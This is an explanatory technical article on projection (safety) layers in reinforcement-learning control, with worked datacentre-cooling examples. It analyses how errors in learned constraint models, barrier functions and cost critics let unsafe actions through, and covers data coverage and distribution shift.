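# Errors in learned constraint models and the unsafe actions that projection layers let through

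## What does a projection layer do, and what must it know?

A projection layer, often called a safety layer in the literature, is a safety mechanism for controllers built with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. It sits between the controller and the machine. Whenever the controller proposes an action, the layer uses a model of the machine to predict whether that action would push some measured quantity past its limit. The layer passes the action through unchanged if the predicted value is within the limit, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe. Designers usually fit the model to data, so the layer's protection is limited by the accuracy of the fit.

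The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a large commercial system for datacentre cooling, in which a controller adjusts fan speeds and water flow to regulate the temperature and airflow around the servers. In this example, the controller is the agent, the sensor readings at one moment are the state s, and the pair of adjustments is the action a, which takes the hall to a new state, s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to earn more reward, for instance for using little electricity.

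Suppose the operator also requires the air to stay at or below 27 °C at every step. Temperature is then the safety signal, c̄(s), and 27 °C is its limit, C. The headroom, d(s) = C − c̄(s), is how far the temperature is below the limit. A violation is a step at which the true temperature exceeds the limit, whatever the model predicted.

### Why the limit has to hold at every step

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a looser requirement. In the standard formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total cost of a run within a budget. If the cost is 1 for every minute above 27 °C and the budget is 5 a day, a policy that overheats the hall for fifty minutes on one day in ten meets the budget but may still ruin the servers. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a constraint in expectation allows unsafe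 actions as long as they are rare on average. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), budgets suit quantities such as total energy use, but avoiding accidents requires a per-step constraint.

In theory, setting the budget to zero gives the per-step guarantee, because nonnegative costs can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that in practice a budget close to zero often leaves the agent unable to improve or still over budget, because the algorithm has trouble identifying which actions were at fault in a run of thousands of steps.

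Penalties in the reward have a similar weakness. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle; hitting it was a quick way to start a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm collided less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored further targets. An agent that learns from collision penalties also has to collide to receive them, whatever their size.

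### The projection problem and the linear model

A projection layer leaves the reward alone and acts on each action separately. Write μ(s) for the proposed action, the policy's output, and a* for the executed action, the one that the layer passes on. The layer solves

a* = argmin over a of ½‖a − μ(s)‖², subject to c(s, a) ≤ C,

where c(s, a) is the value that the safety signal will have after the action. Among all actions that keep the signal within its limit, a* is the one at the smallest Euclidean distance from the proposal.

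Everything in this problem is available at decision time except c(s, a). For some constraints, a formula gives its value. Pham and colleagues wrote their robot's joint limits by hand. The next joint angle is the current angle plus the commanded step, so the constraint can be computed by addition. There is no such formula for the temperature of a server hall one minute from now.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, therefore learned the missing function from data, in a deliberately simple form:

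c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa.

ĝ(s) is a list with one number for each component of the action, and ĝ(s)ᵀa is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its number. Each number estimates how fast the next safety signal changes with that component. The true rates are the constraint sensitivity, g(s), and the hat marks the learned estimate. A small neural network computes ĝ(s) from the state, so the estimate can vary with the state in a complicated way, but for any given state the predicted response is linear in the action. The formula has no term for drift, the change that would occur even if the action were zero (for example, because servers keep producing heat), or for the remainder, any part of the response that is not linear in the action.

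Training needs only single transitions: a state, an action and the state that followed. If D is a collection of them and w the weights of the network, training minimises

Σ over (s, a, s′) in D of [c̄(s′) − (c̄(s) + ĝ(s; w)ᵀa)]².

The loss compares predicted with observed signals. The data contain no direct measurements of the sensitivity, so the model learns it only indirectly. Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and found that a single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough. They trained the network once, before reinforcement learning began. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the linear model alongside the policy to address distribution shift, because a policy that improves will visit states and choose actions unlike those in the original data.

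With the linear model in place, and one constraint to worry about, the projection has a closed-form solution:

λ = max{0, (ĝ(s)ᵀμ(s) − d(s)) / ‖ĝ(s)‖²}, and a* = μ(s) − λĝ(s).

The numerator is the predicted overshoot, which is the predicted rise in the signal minus the headroom. If it is negative, λ is zero and the layer leaves the proposed action unchanged. If it is positive, the layer moves the action along −ĝ(s), the direction in which the signal should fall fastest, just far enough to remove the predicted overshoot.

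In an invented example, the hall is at 26 °C, 1 °C below its limit. One unit of action is a ten-point change in fan speed or water flow. The model gives ĝ(s) = (−0.3, −0.4), so it predicts that one more unit of fan speed lowers the next temperature by 0.3 °C and one more unit of water flow lowers it by 0.4 °C. To save electricity, the policy proposes (−2, −2). The predicted rise is 1.4 °C, which overshoots the limit by 0.4 °C. Dividing the overshoot by ‖ĝ(s)‖² = 0.25 gives λ = 1.6, and the executed action is (−1.52, −1.36), which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 27 °C. The layer restores more water flow than fan speed because the model assigns water flow the larger effect.

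With several constraints, each gets its own network and its own λ, and the layer applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is exact if at most one constraint is active at the solution. Dalal and colleagues defend this assumption for an agent avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is nearest at a time, and they reported no violations in their four simulated tasks. When two constraints are active at once, such as limits on temperature and pressure, correcting for one can violate the other even if both models are perfect. The designer then needs a general solver for quadratic programs (problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints). The formula is also valid only if some safe action exists, and it includes no upper bound on fan speed.

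### Barrier functions and cost critics

Instead of the temperature alone, a designer can model how the whole state moves. Narava and colleagues fit a control-affine model,

s′ ≈ s + f̂(s) + Ĝ(s)a,

which may be nonlinear in the state but is linear in the action. The term f̂(s) is the predicted change at zero action, so this model does represent drift. The matrix Ĝ(s) holds the effect of each action component on each state variable.

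Safety enters through a control barrier function: a function h of the state that is non-negative wherever the system is safe. The layer accepts only actions that satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

If h is the headroom and 1 °C is left, then with α = 0.2 the next step must leave at least 0.8 °C, and the one after that at least 0.64 °C. Headroom can shrink towards zero, but it never becomes negative if the condition actually holds at every step. A small α makes the layer intervene early and gently. At α = 1 the condition reduces to h(s′) ≥ 0, the plain per-step limit. Work on robot arms often uses the continuous-time version, ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is now an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

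This formulation still contains the constraint sensitivity, as the product ĝ(s) = −Ĝ(s)ᵀ∇h(s), where h is the headroom and ∇h is its gradient with respect to the state. An error in Ĝ therefore causes an error in the constraint on the action. In continuous time that constraint is linear in the action for any smooth h, but in the discrete-time form it is linear only if h is linear in the state. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of per-step methods, that an earlier barrier-function method of this type assumes that the dynamics are affine in the action and that a learned uncertainty estimate has accurate confidence intervals.

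For actions that cause harm many steps later, a designer may prefer a cost critic. This neural network, Q_c(s, a), estimates the total discounted future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The layer requires Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ for some small threshold δ. The critic doesn't have to be linear in the action, so the projection no longer has a closed-form solution.

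Dalal and colleagues tried a network of this shape for their one-step signal. It corrected actions to safe ones, but they abandoned it because it needed gradient descent at every decision, was numerically unstable when action components differed in scale, and could settle in a local minimum. Zhang and colleagues accept these drawbacks. Their Unrolling Safety Layer moves the action down the critic's gradient for at most 20 iterations, changing each component by at most 0.05 per iteration, which is enough to bring a component from 1 to 0. The loop ends after the twentieth iteration even if the predicted cost is still too high.

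The alternative is to replace the critic with its tangent at the proposed action. The critic's gradient there, ∇ₐQ_c, replaces ĝ(s), and the projection again has a closed-form solution. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) do this for a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic predicts whether the robot will avoid a terminal failure, such as a fall, over a short horizon (half a second worked best). They note that the tangent becomes less accurate the further the correction moves the action.

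### What the layer's approval means

When a projection layer lets an action through, the action is safe according to the model. If the model is wrong, the hall can still overheat even when the optimisation satisfies the constraint exactly. Zhao and colleagues note that a formal guarantee for the Unrolling Safety Layer would need a perfect cost function, which is hard to prove.

Return to the hall at 26 °C and let the true response be twice as strong as the model's estimate.

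- **An unsafe action passed unchanged.** The policy proposes (−1, −1). The model predicts a rise of 0.7 °C, within the headroom, and the layer does nothing. The true rise is 1.4 °C and the hall reaches 27.4 °C.
- **A correction that stays unsafe.** The policy proposes (−2, −2) and the layer executes (−1.52, −1.36), as before. The predicted temperature is 27 °C, the true one 28 °C. The layer intervened, and reduced the damage, but did not prevent the violation.

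Errors in direction are worse than errors in size. Ju and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the modelled and real dynamics biases the estimated sensitivity and can make the projection adjust actions in an inconsistent direction. When an action has more than one component, such an adjustment can turn a safe proposal into an unsafe action.

Now let the true response be half the estimate.

- **A safe action changed needlessly.** The proposal (−2, −2) would have warmed the hall by only 0.7 °C. The layer cuts it back all the same, and the operator pays for cooling that nobody needed.

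The last of these is not a violation, so it will never appear in a log of violations. It matters because the usual remedies for the other two make it more common.

Both problems, missed danger and disruptive intervention, occur in the layers that researchers now add to vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) placed a barrier-function layer called AEGIS after such a policy. This raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% on the paper's own simulated benchmark, with the arm restricted to translational movement. A later layer, presented in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), protects the whole arm instead of only the gripper, and raised the share on the same benchmark from 23.1% to 91.2%.

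AEGIS uses a simple motion model fixed in advance and estimates only the obstacle's position and shape. Its guarantee assumes that the estimated shape fully encloses the real one. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. They add that parts of the arm not covered by the constraint sometimes hit things too. They also warn that a naive barrier layer may treat an object the robot needs as an obstacle and block a movement the task requires.

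Corrections can also disrupt the task, whether or not they were necessary. Avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm at a height that was rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may behave erratically there. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran AEGIS again on a smaller set of episodes. It avoided collisions in 64.7% of them and finished the task in 62.8%, but did both in only 47.2%. They attribute part of the shortfall to the projection itself, because the nearest safe action keeps the arm away from the obstacle at the current step but doesn't indicate how to get around it.

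## How does an error in the model become a violation?

The true value of the safety signal after an action a is

c̄(s′) = c̄(s) + b(s) + g(s)ᵀa + r(s, a).

The equation is exact because the remainder r(s, a) contains everything the drift b(s) and the linear term miss, including any curvature in the response. The linear model of Dalal and colleagues predicts only c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa, so its error for action a is b + (g − ĝ)ᵀa + r (omitting s from here on).

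When the layer corrects an action, it moves the action exactly onto the predicted limit. That means c̄ + ĝᵀa* = C, or equivalently ĝᵀa* = d. The amount by which the true signal exceeds its limit is then

c̄(s′) − C = b + gᵀa* + r − d = b + (g − ĝ)ᵀa* + r.

The headroom has cancelled, and the excess equals the prediction error at the executed action. If the model predicts a temperature 0.3 °C too low, the server hall ends up 0.3 °C over its limit. The triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities turn this into a bound:

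excess ≤ |b| + ‖g − ĝ‖ ‖a*‖ + |r|.

The middle term is a product, so an error in the sensitivity adds little when the executed action is small and more as the action grows. Drift adds the same error whatever the action. In two of Dalal and colleagues' simulated tasks, the policy steers a spaceship between walls by firing its thrusters. A ship already moving towards a wall gets closer to it even with the thrusters off, and no choice of ĝ can represent that, because ĝᵀa is zero whenever a is zero. Adding a drift estimate b̂ to the model reduces the first term to |b − b̂|.

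When the layer passes an action unchanged, the model predicts headroom of d − ĝᵀμ, and a violation occurs only if the prediction error is larger than that. A corrected action has no predicted headroom, so even a small error can cause a violation.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a constraint has headroom 0.2, true sensitivity g = (1, 0.5), and no drift or remainder. The model has learned ĝ = (1, 0), which is correct for the first component of the action but gives the second no effect. The policy proposes the action (0.6, 0.8).

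The model predicts a rise of 0.6, which exceeds the headroom by 0.4. Since ‖ĝ‖² = 1, the multiplier λ is 0.4 and the layer executes (0.2, 0.8). The predicted change is now 0.2, exactly the headroom. The true change is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the signal exceeds its limit by 0.4. The decomposition gives the same violation, (0, 0.5)ᵀ(0.2, 0.8) = 0.4. The bound gives 0.5 × 0.825 ≈ 0.41, which is close to the true violation because the executed action points in nearly the same direction as the error.

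With the true sensitivity, the overshoot is 0.8 and λ = 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64, which gives (−0.04, 0.48).

| Action | Predicted change | True change | True excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Executed (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correct projection (−0.04, 0.48) | −0.04 | 0.2 | 0 |

The learned layer halved the excess, but most of the remaining danger came from the action's second component. The correct projection reduces that component from 0.8 to 0.48. The learned layer left it at 0.8 because it corrects actions only along ĝ, whose second component is zero.

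### Errors of size, direction and sign

The same fact gives a more informative formula. Split the true sensitivity into a part along ĝ and a part g⊥ at right angles to it: g = ρĝ + g⊥, where ρ = gᵀĝ / ‖ĝ‖². The correction cannot change g⊥ᵀa, so this quantity keeps the value it had in the proposal. Without drift or remainder,

excess = (ρ − 1)d + g⊥ᵀμ.

Suppose first that the model gets the direction right and only the size wrong, so that g⊥ is zero. If the true response is twice the estimate, ρ = 2 and the excess equals the headroom, which is why the hall at 26 °C ended up at 28 °C in the earlier example. With only 0.1 °C of headroom, it would have ended up 0.1 °C above the limit. Past the limit, where d is negative, overestimating the response becomes the problem. If the hall is already 1 °C over and the true response is half the estimate, the layer chooses an action that it predicts will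 cool the hall by 1 °C, and the hall stays 0.5 °C above the limit.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests an error in size in simulation, although with a planner that searches over whole paths instead of a projection layer. The planner had exact distances to an obstacle and a boundary, but its internal model had an 80% error in speed. It planned safe paths and then broke the constraints in three of five runs. With correct dynamics and noisy distances, it instead stopped short of its goal, avoiding unsafe regions that did not exist. Five runs in one simulated setting are weak evidence, but they illustrate why errors in the response to actions should be considered separately from errors in the measured signal.

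Unlike an error in size, an error in direction causes an excess that doesn't shrink closer to the limit. In the worked example, ρ = 1, so the excess is g⊥ᵀμ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, regardless of the headroom. The excess depends on what the policy proposes. If a larger second component earns more reward, training will increase that component, and the layer will not respond.

The sign of gᵀĝ matters most, because a correction changes the true signal by −λgᵀĝ. If the angle between g and ĝ is below 90°, the correction lowers the true signal, though perhaps not far enough. If the angle is above 90°, the correction raises it. Suppose g is still (1, 0.5) and the headroom is still 0.2, but the model has the wrong sign for the first component, so ĝ = (−1, 0.5). The policy proposes (−0.3, 0.8), which is safe because it would raise the true signal by only 0.1. The model predicts a rise of 0.7, so λ = 0.5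 / 1.25 = 0.4 and the layer executes (0.1, 0.6). This raises the true signal by 0.4, which exceeds the headroom, so the layer has turned a safe proposal into a violation. This is an example of the inconsistent corrections that Ju and colleagues warn about.

Sign errors are most likely where the estimated sensitivity is close to zero, and the closed-form solution amplifies them there. It divides the predicted overshoot by ĝᵀĝ, so the length of the correction is the overshoot divided by ‖ĝ‖. Suppose the signal is already 0.1 over its limit and the policy proposes (0, 0). The layer outputs (−5, 0) if ĝ = (0.02, 0), and (5, 0) if ĝ = (−0.02, 0). A difference of 0.04 between the estimates, which could easily be training noise, changes the action by 10. If the actuator accepts only values from −1 to 1, the machine goes to full reverse in one case and full forward in the other. Adding a small constant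 to the denominator limits the length of the correction, but it doesn't correct a wrong sign, and the corrected action no longer brings even the predicted signal down to the limit.

If the true sensitivity is also near zero, the action may have too little influence to bring the signal back. Work on barrier functions commonly excludes this case by assumption. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) assume in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* that if a controller could keep a set of states safe in the model, it could also keep that set safe on the real machine. They argue that this holds if the machine has the same actuation capability as the model.

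### Why small errors still cause frequent violations

The amount by which a corrected action exceeds the limit equals the model's prediction error. If that error is symmetric about zero, about half of the corrected actions violate the limit, whether the typical error is 1 °C or 0.001 °C. Making the model ten times as accurate therefore makes the violations ten times smaller but no less frequent.

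If the prediction error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, an action that passes unchanged with 0.5 °C of headroom causes a violation about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, it almost never does. Greater accuracy reduces violations only when an action has headroom, and a projected action has none, because the nearest acceptable action to an unacceptable proposal is always on the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) includes this property in its definition of a projection safeguard.

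The number of affected steps depends on how often the layer intervenes. When the action has only one component, the layer replaces every proposal it rejects in a given state with the same boundary action, so one error in the model affects all of them. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training run in which a filter based on a learned model mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The policy stopped improving because the estimated value of an action hardly varied across the range and so didn't indicate which way to adjust. Adding a penalty that grows with the distance to the filter's accepted set pushed the policy toward proposing acceptable actions itself.

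*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the boundary effect outside reinforcement learning. It took three engineering problems (a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network) and replaced one constraint in each with a learned model. For each of 1,000 objectives per problem, an optimiser searched the decisions that the model accepted for the one with the lowest objective value, and a simulation then checked that decision against the true constraint. With no margin, 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of the decisions, respectively, violated the true constraint. The water network had the highest violation rate although its model was far more accurate than the others, explaining over 99% of the variance in its training data against 76–90% for the other two.

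These rates are worse than they look because Thind and colleagues had fitted the models to overestimate the constraint at most training points, so a random decision on the boundary should have been safe more often than not. The optimiser apparently found points where the models underestimated it. In a separate test, a margin large enough to cover the model's error at about 90% of random inputs covered it at as few as 17% of the optimiser's decisions. In almost every run, the margin covered the error more often at random points equally close to the predicted boundary than at the optimiser's decisions. When the researchers added a term to the objective that pulled the optimiser away from the boundary, the margin covered the error at all of its decisions in 28 of 30 runs.

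A projection layer minimises distance to the proposed action rather than a cost function, so it doesn't search for actions whose effect the model underestimates. A policy trained for reward might, if those actions also earn the most reward. The violation rate can then exceed one half, which is the rate for symmetric errors.

Dalal and colleagues recorded no violations, which is compatible with all this. In their ball tasks, the layer's limit was 0.1 inside the walls of a cube with sides of length 1, but they counted a violation only when the ball left the cube. An action could therefore exceed the layer's limit slightly without being counted as a violation.

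### From one step to a whole run

The layer measures the signal again at every step, so an excess at one step is part of the known starting point at the next. This keeps excesses from adding up over a run of thousands of steps, which would eventually make even a tiny error dangerous. For the plain per-step limit, the bound above applies to each corrected step separately, provided the layer can always find an action that the model accepts.

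Barrier functions allow some accumulation, because they require only part of an excess to disappear at each step. Suppose model error makes the true headroom fall short of the required value by at most ε:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε.

Adding ε/α to both sides gives h(s′) + ε/α ≥ (1 − α)(h(s) + ε/α). If h + ε/α starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, so h never falls below −ε/α. The worst excess is ε at α = 1 and 5ε at α = 0.2. It is larger at α = 0.2 because the layer requires only a fifth of the excess to be removed at each step, while the error adds another ε.

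Control theorists call the general property input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, consider a controller whose intended action reaches the machine with a disturbance added to it. If v̄ is the largest size of that disturbance, a safe set {h ≥ 0} is input-to-state safe when the system never leaves the slightly larger set

{h + γ(v̄) ≥ 0}

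after starting in it, for every v̄ up to some maximum. Here γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0, so a smaller disturbance means a smaller possible violation. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same definition to humanoid robots.

A controller can be safe under a perfect model and still lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²a with the limit x ≤ 2. The action a = 0 is safe because x decays towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the action and x starts at 2, the rate of change is −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows without bound. If the controller uses a = −x² instead, x never exceeds 2 + v̄²/4.

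### Only the error along the barrier's gradient counts

A learned model can be wrong about every variable in the state. Most of this error may not matter for safety, and a bound that counts all of it will be needlessly loose. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, therefore measure the error by its effect on the barrier function alone. Let the true dynamics be ṡ = f(s) + G(s)a, and let f̂ and Ĝ be the model's versions. The chain rule gives

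ḣ = ∇hᵀ(f̂ + Ĝa) + ∇hᵀ[(f − f̂) + (G − Ĝ)a].

The first term is the predicted rate of change of h. The second is the projected disturbance, δ, which is the inner product of the barrier's gradient with the error in the predicted motion. Any part of the error perpendicular to the gradient therefore does not affect δ. For a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, a limit on pitch angle and pitch rate does not involve horizontal position. The model may then be badly wrong about position without compromising safety, as long as it predicts the pitch well. However, a model with a small overall error can be unsafe if the whole error lies along the gradient. When h is the headroom, −δ is the continuous-time counterpart of the one-step prediction error.

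Projection-to-state safety has the same definition as input-to-state safety, with the size of δ in place of the size of the full disturbance. For a linear α(r) = kr with k > 0, the enlarged set follows in a few lines. The layer enforces the barrier condition on the predicted rate, which must be at least −kh. If |δ| never exceeds δ̄, the true rate satisfies

ḣ ≥ −kh − δ̄.

Set η = h + δ̄/k. Then η̇ ≥ −kη, so η(t) ≥ η(0)e^(−kt), and η stays non-negative if it starts that way. Therefore

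h ≥ −δ̄/k

throughout the run. At h = −δ̄/k the right-hand side of the inequality for ḣ is zero, so h cannot fall any further. (The 2020 paper prints this threshold without its minus sign.)

If the headroom in the server hall can shrink 0.1 °C per minute faster than predicted and k is 0.2 per minute, the air can exceed its limit by at most 0.5 °C. Raising k to 1 per minute reduces this maximum to 0.1 °C. But a larger k also lets the temperature approach the limit faster. If the policy takes larger actions as a result, the term (G − Ĝ)a grows, and so does δ̄.

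The bound requires a finite δ̄. In Kolathaya and Ames's runaway example, the disturbance to the action is only 1, but its effect on h is −x², which grows in magnitude without limit as the state moves away from the origin. No finite δ̄ covers that effect, so the bound does not apply.

### Tests on a Segway and a walking robot

In a 2019 study, Taylor and colleagues changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15% without updating the safety filter's model, and h fell below zero twice. They then collected data over ten experiments and trained small neural networks to estimate the missing action-dependent and action-independent parts of ḣ. With these estimates in the filter, h stayed above zero. On a real Segway with a limit on pitch rate, data from three runs produced the same improvement.

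The 2020 tests measured how much learning had strengthened the bound. In a simulation with input delay and sensor noise, the Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point. On hardware, it had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate inside an ellipse while following a path that would otherwise have tipped it over. After training, Taylor and colleagues ran the Segway once more and computed δ along the trajectory, first without the learned estimates and then with them. They took the largest value in each case as δ̄ and calculated the corresponding lower bound on h. In both tests, learning reduced δ̄ and raised the bound, and the measured h stayed above it.

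The last of these results is little evidence that the bound will hold on the next run, because δ̄ came from the same trajectory that the bound was supposed to describe. Any run that meets the predicted barrier condition must stay above a bound computed from its own worst disturbance, so the agreement mainly checks the measurements. Guaranteeing the bound before a run requires a δ̄ that holds at every state the machine might reach, as the theorem assumes. The 2020 paper leaves methods for estimating such a δ̄ from data to future work.

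*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of a two-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones. The barrier functions measured how far a foot landed from the edge of the permitted area. In simulation, the team multiplied the inertia of the limbs by ten but left the controller's model unchanged. The foot missed a 4 cm stone by 2.0 cm and the robot fell. After three rounds of learning, the worst violation was 0.3 cm. On the real robot, joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia were enough to cause a 9.2 cm violation with stones specified as 8 cm wide. Two rounds of learning reduced this to 1.9 cm, and the team used 10 cm stones to allow for the remaining error.

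A walking robot falls over if it tries varied actions, so Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues could not collect the data needed to separate errors in the sensitivity from errors in the drift. Instead, they learned δ directly, as a function of the state under the current controller. Because δ contains (G − Ĝ)a, it changes when a new controller chooses different actions in the same states, so they repeated the learning after each change of controller. In reinforcement learning the policy changes throughout training, so a δ̄ measured under one version of the policy may be too small for the next.

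## Why can a model that predicts well still mislead the layer?

Training fits the model to the value of the next safety signal, while the projection depends on how that value would change under other actions. Accuracy in the first does not guarantee accuracy in the second. At a single state, and without drift or a remainder, the prediction error for an action a is eᵀa, with e = g − ĝ. The average squared error is then

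eᵀMe, where M is the average of aaᵀ over the actions in the data.

If no action in the training data has a component in some direction, the model's error in that direction adds nothing to the training loss. The error can mislead the layer once the policy proposes an action with a component along it.

### A perfect fit with the wrong sensitivity

Suppose a machine has two controls, and every action in the data has a₁ = a₂. The signal's true sensitivity to the controls is (1, −1), so their effects cancel and no recorded action changes the signal. A model with ĝ = (0, 0) therefore has zero loss on the training data and on held-out data from the same source. If the policy then proposes (0.8, −0.8), the model predicts no change and the layer approves the action, but the signal rises by 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

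More data of the same kind would not identify the sensitivity, because every estimate of the form (k, −k) fits equally well. One of these estimates, (−1, 1), has both signs wrong and would make the layer's corrections raise the signal.

Real logs rarely contain exactly equal actions, but logs in which the actions differ only slightly are not much better. If a₁ − a₂ has a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero, the model with ĝ = (0, 0) has a typical prediction error of 0.05. An engineer might well accept an error of that size, although the error at (0.8, −0.8) is 32 times as large.

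### How much the actions have to vary

In general, the actions must vary in every direction at similar states. *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise version of this condition for control-affine models. With m action components, there are m sensitivities and a drift to determine, so the data must contain m + 1 points whose vectors (a, 1) are linearly independent. In the example above, every such vector has the form (t, t, 1), so the vectors span only two of the required three dimensions.

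If the condition holds, the set of models consistent with the data is bounded at every state. The proof assumes noise-free data and a known limit on how fast the model error can change between states. The set can still be very large, because the bound grows with the distance to the data points and is loose if the actions were nearly parallel. Taylor and colleagues note that the set is small only where the nearby data contain a variety of actions.

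For the linear model, M shows how far a low prediction error can be trusted. If ν is its smallest eigenvalue, then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ (root-mean-square prediction error) / √ν.

When the action components are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, ν is 1/3 and the sensitivity error is at most about 1.7 times the prediction error, so a model that predicts well also has a good sensitivity. When a₁ = a₂, ν is zero and the prediction error doesn't bound the sensitivity error.

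Layers that use the tangent of a cost critic take the critic's slope as their sensitivity, so they can also be misled by a critic that predicts cost accurately but has the wrong slope. If the critic's error is 0.01 sin(100a), for example, it never exceeds 0.01, but the error in its slope reaches 1. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), on training four-legged robots, notes that a small prediction error limits the error in the derivative only if the curvature is also bounded, and that minimising squared prediction error does not ensure that. The linear model's simplicity is an advantage here, because its predictions can't ripple in this way as the action changes.

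*Open-DiffLoco* and *BlinkMimic* (2026) both try to improve the model's derivatives directly. *Open-DiffLoco* proposes training the model on derivatives taken from a simulator. *BlinkMimic*, which trains humanoid robots using the gradients of a learned model, builds the structure of the simulator's integration rule into that model, on the grounds that this is more useful than extra prediction accuracy. Both methods need a simulator, or at least its equations, and a designer who has to learn a constraint from plant logs may have neither.

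### When the state determines the action

Dalal and colleagues found that data collected by holding one random action for a whole episode gave better regression accuracy but a worse safety layer than data with a new random action at every step. They called this counter-intuitive and concluded that how exploratory the data is matters more than a low validation error. They gave no figures and did not investigate the cause.

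A plausible explanation is that when the action stays the same, it can be inferred from the state. In the spaceship tasks, the state includes the ship's velocity, and damping slows the ship, so under constant thrust a it settles at a speed proportional to a. As an invented example, suppose the drift at this speed is 0.9a and the true sensitivity is 0.1. The signal then changes by 0.9a + 0.1a = a per step, so a learned sensitivity of ĝ = 1 fits perfectly, though it is ten times too large. Now suppose the ship approaches a wall with a drift of 0.45 and the layer evaluates a reverse thrust of −0.5. The model predicts that the signal will fall by 0.5, but it rises by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

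With a new random action at every step, the current thrust averages zero and is unrelated to the velocity, so the best fit is the correct ĝ = 0.1. The drift remains as a prediction error, which makes the regression look worse even though the sensitivity is right. This would explain both parts of the finding, but it is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on these tasks.

Work on larger learned models also suggests that a model can predict well without capturing the effects of actions. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a predictor can stop depending on the action in situations where the policy that collected the data varied its actions little. The predictor then forecasts what usually happens next, whatever action it receives. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) reports that a robot model trained on demonstrations had low state error but became unreliable when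 the researchers perturbed the actions beyond those in the demonstrations.

Random actions are easy to collect in a simulator. Dalal and colleagues motivate their method with logs from real plants, where people or existing software choose the actions, but their experiments did not use such logs. A cooling controller typically speeds up the fans when the servers are busy. Suppose busy servers add 0.5 °C per step and the controller always responds with one unit of fan speed, which removes 0.3 °C. In the log, each unit of fan speed is followed by a rise of 0.2 °C, so the linear model learns ĝ = +0.2. A layer with this model would slow the fans to cool the hall.

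Adding a drift term does not solve the problem by itself, because the log fits both the correct pair, b̂ = 0.5 and ĝ = −0.3, and the incorrect pair, b̂ = 0.2 and ĝ = 0. To tell the two pairs apart, someone has to vary the fan speed while the servers are busy.

### Distribution shift from the policy and the layer

Even when the actions in the training data are varied, the model learns their effects only in the states where they were tried. Dalal and colleagues ended each data-collection episode when the agent broke a constraint, to mimic plants in which a conservative backup controller takes over. No episode continues past the limit, and episodes that come near it are more likely to be cut short, so the data are sparse near the limit, where the layer makes most of its corrections. The problem could be worse in a real plant, because much of the data near the limit would come from the backup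 controller, which may respond in nearly the same way each time.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a dataset of this kind in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. In 1,000 training trajectories, an expert controller steered randomly in open space but took evasive action near the obstacle. Only 50 further trajectories were random throughout. A safety filter trained on these data confidently classified some unsafe states as safe.

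The policy then changes which states matter. If a warm hall saves electricity, a policy trained to save electricity will learn to keep the hall close to the 27 °C limit, whatever temperatures the original log contains. The layer adds to this shift because each correction puts the predicted temperature exactly at the limit.

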